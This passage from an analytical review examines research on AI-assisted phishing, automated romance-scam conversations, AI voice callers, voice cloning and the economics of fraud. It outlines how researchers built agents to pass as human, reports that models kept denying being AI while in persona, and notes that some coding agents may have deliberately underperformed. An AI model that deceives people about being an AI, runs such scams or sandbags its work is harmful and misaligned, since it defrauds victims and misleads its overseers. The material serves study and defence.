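Differences between the audiences explain much of the gap between 54% and 10%. Heiding's volunteers had agreed to receive targeted emails and had described their interests beforehand. An email about a research opportunity in their field was close to what they had signed up for, so they had little reason to fear the link. The Braunschweig employees had not volunteered, had just received a warning, and were under instructions to delete whatever looked suspicious.

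Comparing the human-written messages helps separate the effect of the audience from that of the models. In Braunschweig, an expert who researched every recipient got clicks from 24% of them, while Heiding's experts got 54% with one template. People wrote both sets of messages, so better AI can't explain that difference. Generic messages also got fewer clicks in Braunschweig, about 4% compared with about 12% in Heiding's study.

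Better AI probably explains some of the rest. The commercial models wrote better, and the agent could keep searching when the first results were poor. Heiding's automated messages had more than four times the control group's click rate, a much larger gain than personalisation produced in Braunschweig. But the control group produced only three clicks, so the multiple is very uncertain.

For an employer, the Braunschweig figure is the more useful starting point, because it comes from real staff reading their work email. Czybik and colleagues consider it a lower bound, because they used modest models and because people in an earlier experiment clicked more often when nobody had warned them. But every message went through an open spam filter, and the invented senders suited a university particularly well. A company whose staff rarely hear from strangers might see a lower rate.

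Neither experiment measured what people did after clicking. Heiding and colleagues say they would like to measure this, including how many people would enter their details on a fake page.

### Messages that people judged but never received

Chen, Wu and colleagues surveyed 56 studies in *SoK* and concluded that most research on generating phishing messages with AI assesses whether the messages resemble plausible phishing. Fewer studies measure whether people click, disclose something or pay. They warn against treating convincing text as proof of an effective attack. Two papers from 2026 show the uses and limits of rating messages.

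*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examined how much personal detail makes a pretext believable. In the study, 180 working adults in the United States entered their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, along with a colleague's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o used these details to write eight emails for each participant. Two mentioned only the workplace, and the rest added progressively more detail, up to the colleague and the project. Participants knew that all the emails were simulated phishing.

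Participants rated the most detailed emails as more convincing than the least detailed, with average scores of 64 and 57 out of 100. More of them also said they would open the link (43.0% compared with 31.9%). Emails with intermediate amounts of detail had weaker effects and were not clearly different from the least detailed.

These percentages measure what participants said they would do, not how often they clicked. In nearly a third of responses to the least personal emails, participants said they would open the link even though they knew it was phishing, which suggests that many were imagining how they would react on an ordinary day. The increase from one level to the next is more informative than the percentages themselves.

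Judging by the participants' explanations, personal details made an email more convincing when they matched someone's actual work and less convincing when they didn't. One participant rejected an email about lesson plans because their job didn't involve any, and another noticed a reference to an events team that didn't exist. About a third of the comments on personal details described them as a reason for doubt. Some participants were also suspicious of the use of email, saying that a real colleague would have shared the document in Microsoft Teams or telephoned them. A model may have access to a person's job title but not to information about how their office normally sends files.

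More detail also changed what people said they would do if they didn't open the link. Reporting the email fell from 37% to 28% of these responses, while deleting it became more common. If employees behave the same way at work, the security team could get fewer warnings about a well-tailored message, even from people it fails to deceive. Francia and colleagues did not test this in a workplace.

A pretext can draw on personal posts as well as workplace information. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five language models search posts from 200 public Instagram accounts for details such as hobbies, recent trips, friendships and moods, and write 17,916 messages based on them. The researchers sent none of the messages to the account holders.

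Most of the new information about a target came from the first few posts, and the researchers concluded that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough. Each message typically contained only one or two real details about the target, such as a musical interest or a holiday, and the model made up most of the other names and places. Short profiles also worked at least as well as longer ones in the Braunschweig study, so a single accurate fact may be enough to make an invented story feel personal.

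Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues surveyed 70 people to see how they would judge the messages. Some participants saw a selection of the AI messages, and the rest saw real phishing emails from a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI messages scored 2.75 for suspicion and the real phishing emails scored 4.44. Participants also found the AI messages slightly less suspicious than genuine business emails from Enron, a defunct American energy company whose internal mail researchers often use.

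The comparison favours the AI in two ways. The real phishing emails came from a database of reported emails, so someone had already recognised each one as phishing, and the most successful ones may be missing from it. The participants also didn't know the people the AI messages addressed. They could tell that a message sounded personal, but they couldn't spot a false claim about a friend or a trip as the account holder could. This matters a great deal because the models invented so many details. The survey shows that the messages looked ordinary to outsiders, but it doesn't show that they would deceive their targets.

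### What newer models might change

All four studies used models that have since been overtaken:

| Study | Models that researched targets or wrote personal messages | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, DeepSeek-R1 14B, Phi-4 14B | Clicks by university staff |
| Heiding and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Clicks by volunteers |
| Francia and colleagues | GPT-4o | Ratings and stated intentions |
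| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.3 | Ratings by people and by other models |

A number followed by B is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. The three models used in Braunschweig were small enough to run on one graphics processor. The researchers had to train Phi-4 further on fictional examples before it wrote usable emails.

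The Braunschweig results suggest that better models could do considerably more with the same information, because the human author got more than twice the click rate working from the same kind of pages. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than their local models had. The hand-written emails came from one person who spent two minutes writing each, so there is no obvious reason to treat their click rate as an upper limit for more advanced models, as Czybik and colleagues do.

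Progress on related tasks has been uneven. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Bissyande, 2026) tested how well 40 AI coding agents could copy a real website, which is what an attacker needs for a false login page. On a scale where the closest copy scored 100%, GPT-5 scored 96% and the older GPT-4o only 27%. But Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are also newer than GPT-4o, scored 21% and 23%. The researchers raise the possibility that some models recognised the danger and did poor work on purpose. They sent no messages to anyone, so their results provide little evidence about persuasion.

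Better writing also can't supply facts that aren't public. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, the most convincing emails named a colleague and a shared project, details the participants had provided themselves. A search engine often won't find such details, but an attacker who has already got into one employee's mailbox will, and can also see how people in that office normally write to each other.

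## Holding conversations automatically, in text and by voice

In the email experiments, the AI's task ended when the recipient clicked. Many frauds make no money until the victim has written back, asked questions and received reassuring answers, sometimes for weeks. Until recently a person had to give those answers, but language models can now do it. In one small experiment, people trusted a model more than they trusted a human playing the same part, though the researchers could not ethically test whether either would have obtained the participants' savings.

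### Why conversation was the expensive part

A program can send one text to a million addresses, but each reply is different and needs its own answer. AOHell could only log the replies it received, and Mitnick had to make every call himself. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) sorts online scams by how much conversation they need. A fake lottery win or parcel fee needs very little, so software can send the lure and often collect the money too. In a technical support scam, software sends the lure, but a person has to take over for a short, intense conversation. Both kinds usually bring in less than $2,000 per victim. Scams that build trust over weeks or months can bring in tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars per victim, but someone has to keep the conversation going throughout.

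The main example is romance-baiting, a fraud in which a scammer builds affection or friendship over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake investment. Much of it comes from compounds in Southeast Asia, where crime syndicates force trafficked people to text strangers. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (USENIX Security, 2026), interviewed 145 insiders, from trafficked workers to managers and money launderers, and five victims. The researchers divide the fraud into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker.

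In the hook stage, workers send huge numbers of messages that look like wrong-number texts, or approach people on dating sites and social media. They find out each person's age, job, family situation and investment experience, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. In the line stage, an operator texts the remaining targets every day for weeks or months. The operator typically poses as someone attractive and self-made, and gradually brings up investing. In the sinker stage, a senior specialist takes over and gets the victim onto a fake investment platform. The victim sees early gains, and can often withdraw some of them, before the specialist presses for ever larger deposits.

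Gressel and colleagues worked out how one division of about 300 people in Myanmar was staffed, using floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and figures confirmed by the division's personnel staff. They found that 87% of the workforce handled the first two stages, while the other 13% ran the sinker stage, the money laundering, the technology and the business as a whole. The paper's summary applies the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but other divisions may differ.

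Syndicates screen victims early because operators have limited time for conversation and must spend it on people who are likely to lose a lot, just as spear phishers once had to do with their research. If software did the talking, a syndicate would have less reason to drop anyone. Because workers already follow scripts and hand each victim over to a specialist at the end, a syndicate could also make the change gradually, automating the first two stages and leaving the third as it is. However, none of the insiders knew of a compound that had automated the whole conversation.

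### What software needs to pass for a person

People would soon recognize an ordinary chatbot in a long text conversation because it answers instantly in tidy paragraphs, never writes first and replies as if no time has passed, even after a night. Gressel and colleagues built an agent to overcome these problems for their experiment. Spokoyny and colleagues had to solve many of the same problems for CHATTERBOX, a system that poses as a potential victim to keep real scammers talking.

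The first requirement is memory, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and a friendship of several weeks produces a lot of it. Gressel's agent summarised each day's chat and began the next day with all the summaries and the last 20 messages. CHATTERBOX also had to carry a conversation's history from one app to another, because scammers often ask to switch.

A correspondent also needs a stable persona. Gressel's agent played either a 31-year-old freelance software engineer from Mumbai or a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi, each with hobbies, a family and past relationships. CHATTERBOX had 37 personas with jobs, routines and several AI-generated selfies of the same invented face. Scammers asked for a selfie in 20% of conversations.

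Timing also matters. Gressel's agent waited before replying, split long answers into several short messages and stayed offline overnight. If a participant went quiet, another model checked whether they had already said goodnight before the agent wrote again. In early trials of CHATTERBOX, the model wished people good morning in the evening. The researchers fixed this by giving it the persona's local time with each message.

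Automating these conversations mostly takes ordinary programming around a commercial model, and the system doesn't have to work perfectly. Gressel's agent sometimes forgot a participant's name and once introduced itself a second time, but participants accepted its apology for being forgetful.

Asking such a correspondent whether it is an AI does not help much. Gressel and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five versions of the question, 20 times each, while the models were playing one of these personas. The models kept up the pretence in all 300 answers.

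### The seven-day experiment

Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community and its contacts for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer agreed to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers told them that both partners were people, but one was the AI agent. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished.

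The human partners came from the first author's university and took part as part of their jobs, after six hours of training. They and the agent followed the same broad plan for the week, which the researchers had based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. All conversations were platonic and text-only. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app, to imitate the moment when a scammer recommends a fake trading platform.

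The volunteers then filled in standard questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner and how connected they had felt. The researchers averaged the results into a single trust score, which was higher for the AI. If people trusted the two kinds of partner equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and connection. It also scored higher on reliability and on a scale designed for online relationships, but chance could more easily explain those gaps.

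The AI also got more of the 22 volunteers to comply with its request, 46% (about ten people) compared with 18% (about four) for the human. Because the difference is only about six people, the AI's true advantage could be much smaller or larger. The two also recommended different apps, each with its own pretext. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some volunteers may have had more use for one than the other.

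The volunteers typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and their comments suggest why they preferred it. One described it as a very good listener who was interested in everything he had to say, and another called its company "almost addictive". A human partner gets tired or bored, and a compound worker with dozens of chats open has even less attention to give each one.

However, the study compared the AI with beginners. Compound workers have months of practice, and their managers may beat them if they miss a quota. Gressel and colleagues accept that real operators would probably do better than the human partners in the study. It is therefore still unclear whether the AI would outperform the workers it might replace.

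When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since some volunteers had briefly had doubts during the week but dismissed them. One had asked outright and believed the denial. Hindsight may well explain part of the result, but the result also suggests that the two partners felt noticeably different. A person who knows that an online friend could be a program might do better than these volunteers, who had been told by a researcher that it wasn't.

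The experiment's largest omission is that it never asked volunteers for money, so the 46% can't be used to estimate how many would have paid. Trying a free app takes a few minutes, while a victim of romance-baiting has to send savings to an unfamiliar platform, usually more than once and often despite growing doubts. Insiders said that syndicates give the job of taking money only to their most skilled people, because one mistake can waste weeks of work.

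The experiment also skipped the hook, the stage where a scammer gets a stranger to reply. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day, whereas a stranger who gets a wrong-number text can ignore it, and most people presumably do. Gressel and colleagues argue that their volunteers were more comfortable online than typical victims, so the real danger could be greater. That may be true, but a university had introduced the volunteers to their conversation partners, which gave them much less reason to be careful.

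### How real scam conversations unfold

Spokoyny and colleagues at the University of California San Diego wanted to record these scams as they happened. They gave CHATTERBOX's personas accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky and waited for strangers to write first. Over seven weeks starting in July 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted the personas, and the system held conversations with 568 of them.

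Among conversations of at least ten turns, the average length was 44 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest was 487 messages over 46 days. One conversation from a pilot version was typical. A supposed Ukrainian beautician complimented "Jason", a 53-year-old software engineer, on his posts, and after five days asked to move to WhatsApp. There she sent good-morning messages, photos and news about her meals and exercise, then shared a link to a Bitcoin magazine and offered to teach him to invest. On the twelfth day, she urged him to install a trading app.

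In 63% of conversations, the scammer asked to move to another app, usually WhatsApp. The request came early, though the paper puts the median at 11 messages in one passage and 24 in another. Conversations that moved to WhatsApp were much longer, with medians of 55 to 73 messages, compared with about 20 for those that didn't. Scammers may reserve the move for targets who seem promising, so the difference doesn't prove that the move itself kept people talking.

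Scammers typically revealed payment accounts and cryptocurrency addresses only after 70 or more messages, and most conversations were shorter than that. They revealed something the researchers counted as a lead, such as a web link, an email address or a payment account, in only 17% of conversations, but in 37% of those that moved to WhatsApp.

Spokoyny and colleagues used a language model to classify how the scammers built trust, and found friendliness and flattery in 96% of conversations, claims of authority in 13%, and urgency or scarcity in 7%. Someone who had learned to watch for threats and deadlines would have noticed little wrong. Most of the individual messages are harmless small talk, which is also why the commercial content filters Gressel and colleagues tried did not recognise romance-baiting.

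The seven-day experiment lasted about as long as the average CHATTERBOX conversation, so Gressel's volunteers went through a realistic stretch of the friendship. But in the conversation with "Jason", the request to install an app came five days later than in the experiment, and the request for money would have come later still. Some CHATTERBOX conversations may also have ended early, because CHATTERBOX could not follow scammers to apps other than WhatsApp and the researchers ended some exchanges themselves.

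CHATTERBOX is also evidence that an AI can hold a conversation with people who have professional reasons to be suspicious. Most of the scammers asked at some point whether the persona was real. To avoid wasting time on another scammer, some used "alaye", a word by which Nigerian scammers recognise one another, and the model responded with a polite question about what it meant. At the system's busiest, the language model cost about $2 a day.

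But CHATTERBOX played the victim, which is easier than leading a conversation towards a payment, as an automated fraudster would have to do. A scammer wants the victim to be real, and a lonely person of 60 who is bad with apps can be slow, vague or confused without arousing suspicion. The scammers also sent about 21,000 messages, twice as many as the system's 10,500. People supervised the system too. They approved the first ten exchanges with each scammer, checked in after every ten further messages from the scammer, and confirmed each selfie and each change of app.

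### Automatic callers

A language model needs other software to talk on the telephone. A speech recognition program turns the other person's words into text, the model writes a reply, and a speech synthesis program reads it aloud. Each step takes time, and people notice a silence of even a second or two on the phone. The system also has to judge whether someone has finished speaking or is only pausing to look something up.

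Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built ViKing, an automated voice phishing ("vishing") caller, from commercial services and a version of GPT-4. They recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company and gave each an information sheet that included some secrets. Each participant took three calls. Two were harmless, and in the third ViKing tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number, all fictitious. The participants did not know that the callers were AI.

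The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last:

| Instructions before the calls | Participants who disclosed the secret |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 (77%) |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of confidential information | 23 (38%) |
| A stronger warning, adding that fraudsters had already deceived the company by phone | 20 (33%) |

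Overall, 52% of participants disclosed the secret. The disclosure rate was highest for the chief executive's number (61%) and lowest for the password (44%). Part of that gap arose because ViKing tended to mistake pauses for the end of an answer and interrupt participants who were spelling out a password letter by letter.

Real secretaries might well be more careful, because the participants were protecting made-up secrets, had no job to lose, and had signed up to answer calls helpfully. The warnings made a large difference in this artificial setting, but participants heard them only minutes before the phone rang, so an employee trained months earlier might not benefit as much.

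Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 said they weren't authorised and offered to transfer the caller to a colleague or suggested sending an email, rather than refusing outright or giving false information. ViKing then hung up. A more persistent caller might have taken up the offer, but this response lets a secretary stay polite without having to decide whether the caller is honest.

ViKing did not sound very human. After learning that the callers had been AI, 82% of participants said they had recognised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight probably inflated that figure, as it may have done in Gressel's study. Even so, many people who thought they were talking to a machine must have told it a secret. Legitimate businesses use automated callers too, so people can't conclude from a synthetic voice that a call is fraudulent.

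Participants complained mainly about the voice, the delays and the interruptions. In a quarter of the calls, ViKing was silent for more than 2.1 seconds on average before responding. These are engineering problems that newer technology would probably reduce. Participants who found the voice more realistic were also somewhat more likely to disclose the secret. Each fraudulent call cost about $0.39, nearly three quarters of which was for the synthetic voice.

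ViKing asked for information, which people can give without losing anything at the time. Some of the best evidence on automatic callers that ask for money comes from lawful debt collection. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to people behind on consumer loans, partly through a randomised experiment. The AI callers were substantially less effective than humans at getting people to repay. Lenders could close much of the gap by having humans take over six days after the payment was due. A year later, though, borrowers first called by an AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans. They were also more likely to miss later payments.

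Debt collection is an imperfect comparison, because the borrowers really owed the money and the collectors had not spent weeks befriending them. The technology also dates from early 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a lot since then. Still, AI did better than people in Gressel's experiment, where the request was free, and worse in Choi's study, where it was expensive. Choi's results also suggest that a fraud could work well if software made the early contact and a person asked for the money. The compounds already divide the work this way between junior and senior staff.

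### A human caller with a borrowed voice

Automatic callers and voice cloning are different techniques, though reports of AI phone fraud often confuse them. ViKing replaced the human caller and used stock voices that the participants had no reason to recognise. Voice cloning only changes how a caller sounds, for example to imitate a particular executive or grandchild. This gives the victim false evidence of who is speaking, but on its own it saves no labour, because a person still has to hold each conversation. An attacker could combine the two by having a model talk in a cloned voice. That would require both a quick, convincing conversation and a good likeness, and success at one doesn't prove success at the other.

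Jessica Barker, co-founder of the security company Cygenta, says in an interview in *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026) that cloning a voice takes 12 seconds of audio, and sometimes as little as five. She says attackers use cloned voices more often than deepfake video (synthetic footage that imitates a real person), which they tend to save for specific valuable targets.

In research by Barrington and colleagues, described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), participants judged a cloned voice and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The first result matters more for impersonation, because an employee who hears the boss's voice is unlikely to wonder whether it is synthetic.

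Listeners did even worse in an experiment reported in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), in which 22 people heard 16 short clips of imitation scam calls. Humans recorded half of the clips, and stock AI voices read the same scripts in the other half. The participants classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Most participants took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They were often fairly confident and relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI clips also contained.

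The safer conclusion from the score below 50% is that participants couldn't tell the human and AI voices apart. It probably doesn't mean that AI voices now sound more human than people do, because the researchers had written the hesitations into the scripts, and it is difficult to read an "um" aloud naturally. The experiment also used only two human and two AI voices, so the result could depend heavily on how those four sounded.

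That seems to contradict the ViKing experiment, in which most people said they had noticed the AI. Bhatti's study used newer voices, but the format also matters. A clip of 10 to 15 seconds contains no interruptions or slow replies, which were among the signs that ViKing was an AI. A listener who can ask questions also has more evidence to judge by. This advantage disappears when a human speaks through a cloned voice, since a human knows when to pause and can cope with a surprising question.

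Cloned voices were rare in the text scams that CHATTERBOX recorded. Scammers sent audio in 1.3% of conversations, a total of 13 recordings. Four were AI imitations of Elon Musk, and the other nine were human voices, some wishing the persona good night by name.

### What the industry figures count

*Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 297 senior security leaders by Gartner, a research and consulting company, conducted between March and May 2026. In the previous 12 months, 41% had recorded at least one social engineering incident involving a deepfake in an employee's audio call, and 36% had recorded one in a video call. These results come up often in discussions of voice attacks, and they are easy to overstate. Ordinary methods were more common, with 58% reporting voice or text message phishing and 79% reporting email phishing or business email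 compromise.

The 41% is a share of organisations, so a company with one suspicious call counts the same as one with a hundred. A large employer could easily have one incident among tens of thousands of calls. The figure also doesn't show how many of the attempts worked or what they cost.

The figure also depends on security leaders knowing which calls were fake. Judging by the listening experiments, employees probably can't tell by ear, and few companies record every call for later analysis. Some of the reported deepfakes may have been human impostors, while other deepfakes will have gone unnoticed. These errors push the figure in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

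The survey shows no increase in deepfake calls, despite the title of Gibson's article. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) describes a similar survey of 302 security leaders a year earlier, in which 43% reported an audio incident and 37% a video incident. The small drop since then could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

The second figure, that phone-based lures succeed 40% more often than email, goes back to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecommunications company. Verizon's claim covers only phishing simulations, in which the median click rate was 40% higher by voice and text message than by email.

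The click rates were 2% for phone calls and texts combined and 1.4% for email, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, an announcement from a company that supplied some of the data. The 40% difference is therefore six extra clicks per thousand people. Verizon's chart of non-email results covers only 35 campaigns, and the combined figure doesn't separate calls from texts. By November 2026, Page was reporting that fake texts combined with voice calls had a "success rate" 40% higher than email phishing, although the simulations had measured only clicks.

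Verizon also studied more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, which are better evidence about real attacks. Attackers got in by phishing in 16% of them, the same share as the year before. Pretexting, which Verizon counts separately, accounted for 6%. Verizon says that pretexting often happens by voice and has become a more common way to start ransomware and extortion attacks, but the 6% also includes pretexting by email and text message.

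## What automation does to the cost and profit of an attack

An attacker earns nothing from a click until someone turns it into money, and the successful attacks have to cover the cost of targeting everyone who ignored the message. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, worked out the implications in a series of papers that began in 2010, when people still had to research the targets and talk to them.

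### Why most possible attacks don't pay

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain why so few internet users came to harm even though most ignored most security advice. In one survey, 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates suggested that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year.

Their explanation is that an attacker who works in bulk pays for every attempt and earns only from the successes. The campaign has to be profitable on average, so having some easy victims isn't enough. Suppose 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. An attack this simple might attract 100 attackers, who would all reach the same account and have to share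 it. If the account holds $100, each can expect $1 for a million attempts.

Cheap AI research doesn't make this attack profitable, because automation helps only when enough of the targets yield money. At the $0.03 per person that Czybik and colleagues spent on research and writing, a million attempts would cost $30,000. If a model could find the dog's name for one person in ten and the username for one in ten, the attacker would still get into only one account per 10,000 people, spending $300 to open each $100 account.

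In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. Doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost of a scalable attack, such as generic phishing, but it doubles the cost of a non-scalable attack, because every target takes some work. Herley classes spear phishing and Mitnick's kind of social engineering as non-scalable.

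*Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010), a set of slides on Herley's first paper about this, shows how many more people a mass attack could reach than a targeted one. A documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. Assuming the campaign also cost $2,800, an attacker with the same budget who spends an hour on each target, at the minimum wage, can reach 386 people. Herley's paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), concludes that a targeted attacker has to find targets of well above average value, which is possible only if their value is visible from outside.

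AI spear phishing costs roughly five cents a message, so $2,800 would reach 56,000 people. It is still non-scalable in Herley's sense, because each extra target adds the same five cents, and mailing all 350 million people would cost $17.5 million. But an attacker who spends five cents instead of an hour on each target can be much less selective.

### Implausible messages as a filter

The same reasoning may explain why so many advance-fee fraud emails mention Nigeria. In this fraud, the victim pays upfront for a share of an invented fortune. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say they are from Nigeria?*, looked at a website that catalogues these emails. In 51% of them the money was supposedly in Nigeria, and another 34% named a different West African country. This is puzzling because many people associate Nigeria with this fraud, and a sender who is already lying could easily claim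 to be somewhere else, such as Portugal.

According to Herley, the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that a person has to handle. The fraudster loses money on anyone who replies but becomes suspicious after a week and drops out. An absurd story puts these people off at the start. A more believable story would attract more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but Herley argues that the time wasted on the others would outweigh the gain.

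He also gives a condition for when an attacker can profit without selecting targets. If pursuing one person costs C and a success brings a net gain of G, pursuing everyone is profitable only if the share who will pay is greater than C/(G + C). If one person in a hundred will pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost.

Herley deduced this explanation from the economics and did not test it against fraudsters' results. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* calls the missing data on success rates perhaps the weakest point in his argument. Beginners may send most of the Nigerian emails and earn little, while a few more careful senders do better with other stories. Beginners may use the old format simply because it is cheap. The catalogue contains emails but no data on earnings, so it can't settle this.

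The condition doesn't depend on what motivates the senders of these emails, and it shows what cheap replies would change. Suppose, with invented figures, that each victim is worth $2,000. If each correspondence takes $20 of a person's time, about one respondent in 100 has to pay for the fraudster to break even. If a language model conducts it for 20 cents, one in 10,000 is enough. The fraudster then has little reason to discourage sceptics and can open with a story that many people would believe. Herley says "there's little point in restraint" in the extreme case where pursuing the wrong people is free.

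Cheaper replies also make an attacker less likely to run out of money before an attempt succeeds. In another of Herley's examples, an attacker has $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. The money covers 500 attempts, and there is about a 60% chance that they all fail. At 20 cents an attempt, the same budget would cover 50,000 attempts, which would yield about 50 victims on average.

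Automation would weaken one of Herley's proposed defences, which is to add false prospects, as hobbyists called scam-baiters do when they keep fraudsters talking for fun. He calculated that when victims are already rare, making them ten times rarer among the apparent prospects can reduce the number found by a factor of 1,000. The defence works by using up the fraudster's time, but if software does the talking, false prospects use up only a few cents' worth of computing. They would still be a nuisance to a gang that has a person take over to ask for the money, but the software could use the earlier conversation to decide which prospects to pass on to that person.

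### The profit model

Heiding and colleagues used the results of their email experiment to estimate what AI spear phishing would earn. Their model can be written as:

Profit per message = click rate × conversion rate × payoff − fixed cost − wage × time

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in a gain for the attacker, and the payoff is the size of that gain. The study uses an industry estimate of $136 for the payoff. The fixed cost covers web domains and, for the AI messages, about four cents of computing. The wage is what the attacker could have earned in an honest job, either $34.55 an hour (the US average) or $2.25 (the study's global average). A profit of zero therefore means phishing pays as well as honest work.

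With a conversion rate of 2.35%, the middle of three that they tried, the model gives these results:

| | Generic control | Human experts | AI | AI with human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 11.5% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Labour per message | 15 min | 30 min | 1 min | 4 min 24 s |
| Fixed cost per message | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Profit per hour, US wage | −$33.10 | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $7.40 |
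| Profit per hour, global wage | −$0.80 | $1.20 | $98.00 | $39.70 |

The expected revenue from each AI message is 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or $1.72. Subtracting five cents of fixed costs and 58 cents for a minute of labour at the US wage leaves about $1.09 a message, or $66 an hour. Human corrections reduce the profit because they take more than three extra minutes and barely change the click rate.

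These figures depend heavily on a click rate from volunteers who had agreed to receive targeted emails. At the 10% click rate that Czybik and colleagues found among university staff, expected revenue falls to 32 cents. A minute of labour at the US wage costs more than that, so the attacker loses about $18 an hour. At the global wage, the attacker makes about $14 an hour from the same messages. At this click rate, whether AI spear phishing is profitable depends mainly on the value of the attacker's time.

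### The price of a minute

Heiding and colleagues say that full automation removes the manual work, but the cost model still includes a minute per message, which is how long they took to check an email that needed no changes. An attacker could save that minute by skipping the check and accepting some bad emails.

The assumption that each generic message takes 15 minutes is harder to defend. If an attacker writes one email in 15 minutes and sends it to 10,000 people, the labour costs less than a tenth of a cent per recipient. Generic phishing looks unprofitable in the model mostly because it includes the time to write the same email again for each recipient.

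The estimate for human experts has a similar problem. It allows 30 minutes of labour per message, close to the 34 minutes that the researchers needed, on average, to research and write to four people individually. But the experts in the experiment sent everyone the same template. Without a labour cost for each message, that template would earn $1.72 per recipient and the AI $1.67. Heiding and colleagues doubt that the template would work as well on a larger and more varied group. That is a good reason to expect AI to be more profitable at scale, but their experiment didn't test this.

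A fairer comparison uses the click rates from the university and assumes no labour cost per message for either kind of mass mailing. A personal AI message then earns about 27 cents and a hand-written generic one, with a click rate of 4.1%, earns about 12 cents, so personalisation roughly doubles the return. Part of that difference comes from who received each kind of message. Among staff with public web pages, 5.3% clicked on generic messages, which would have earned about 16 cents each, so the gain from personalisation for the same people is closer to 70%.

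Hand-written spear phishing is surprisingly profitable in this calculation if labour is cheap. The university's expert spent seven minutes on each person and got a 24.2% click rate. At the global wage of $2.25 an hour, the profit is about 50 cents a message after paying for the expert's time, nearly twice the profit from AI-written messages. At the US wage, each message loses more than $3. The result is based on only 24 clicks, and a senior phishing researcher would not normally work for $2.25 an hour. Still, a gang with a short list of good targets and cheap skilled staff could reasonably keep using people. AI has the advantage when there are more targets than people have time to write to.

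### Fifty times the profit

The economic analysis is best known for its finding that AI makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. Its hourly figures are of the same order. At the global wage, an attacker using AI earns about 80 times as much per hour as human experts if the middle conversion rate is assumed, and 36 times as much at the highest rate. The gap is this large mainly because the person running the AI handles 60 messages an hour, while the experts write two. Profit per message rises much less, from $0.60 to $1.63 in the middle case, or about 2.7 times. Profit per message is the more relevant measure for an attacker who is short of targets rather than time.

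Someone also has to build the system. Heiding and colleagues put this at 260 hours of a machine learning engineer's time, worth $16,120, and calculated how many people an attacker would have to target to recover it at the global wage. Repeating their calculation with the university's click rate gives much larger numbers:

| Conversion rate | Targets needed at a 53.8% click rate | Targets needed at a 10% click rate |
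|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | about 16,300 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | about 69,500 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | never breaks even |

The published inputs don't support a further claim, that AI becomes more profitable than human experts at around 5,000 targets whatever the conversion rate. In the middle case, the experts make a small profit on a group of any size, while the AI doesn't recover its development cost until it reaches 9,878 targets. It becomes more profitable than the experts at about 15,600.

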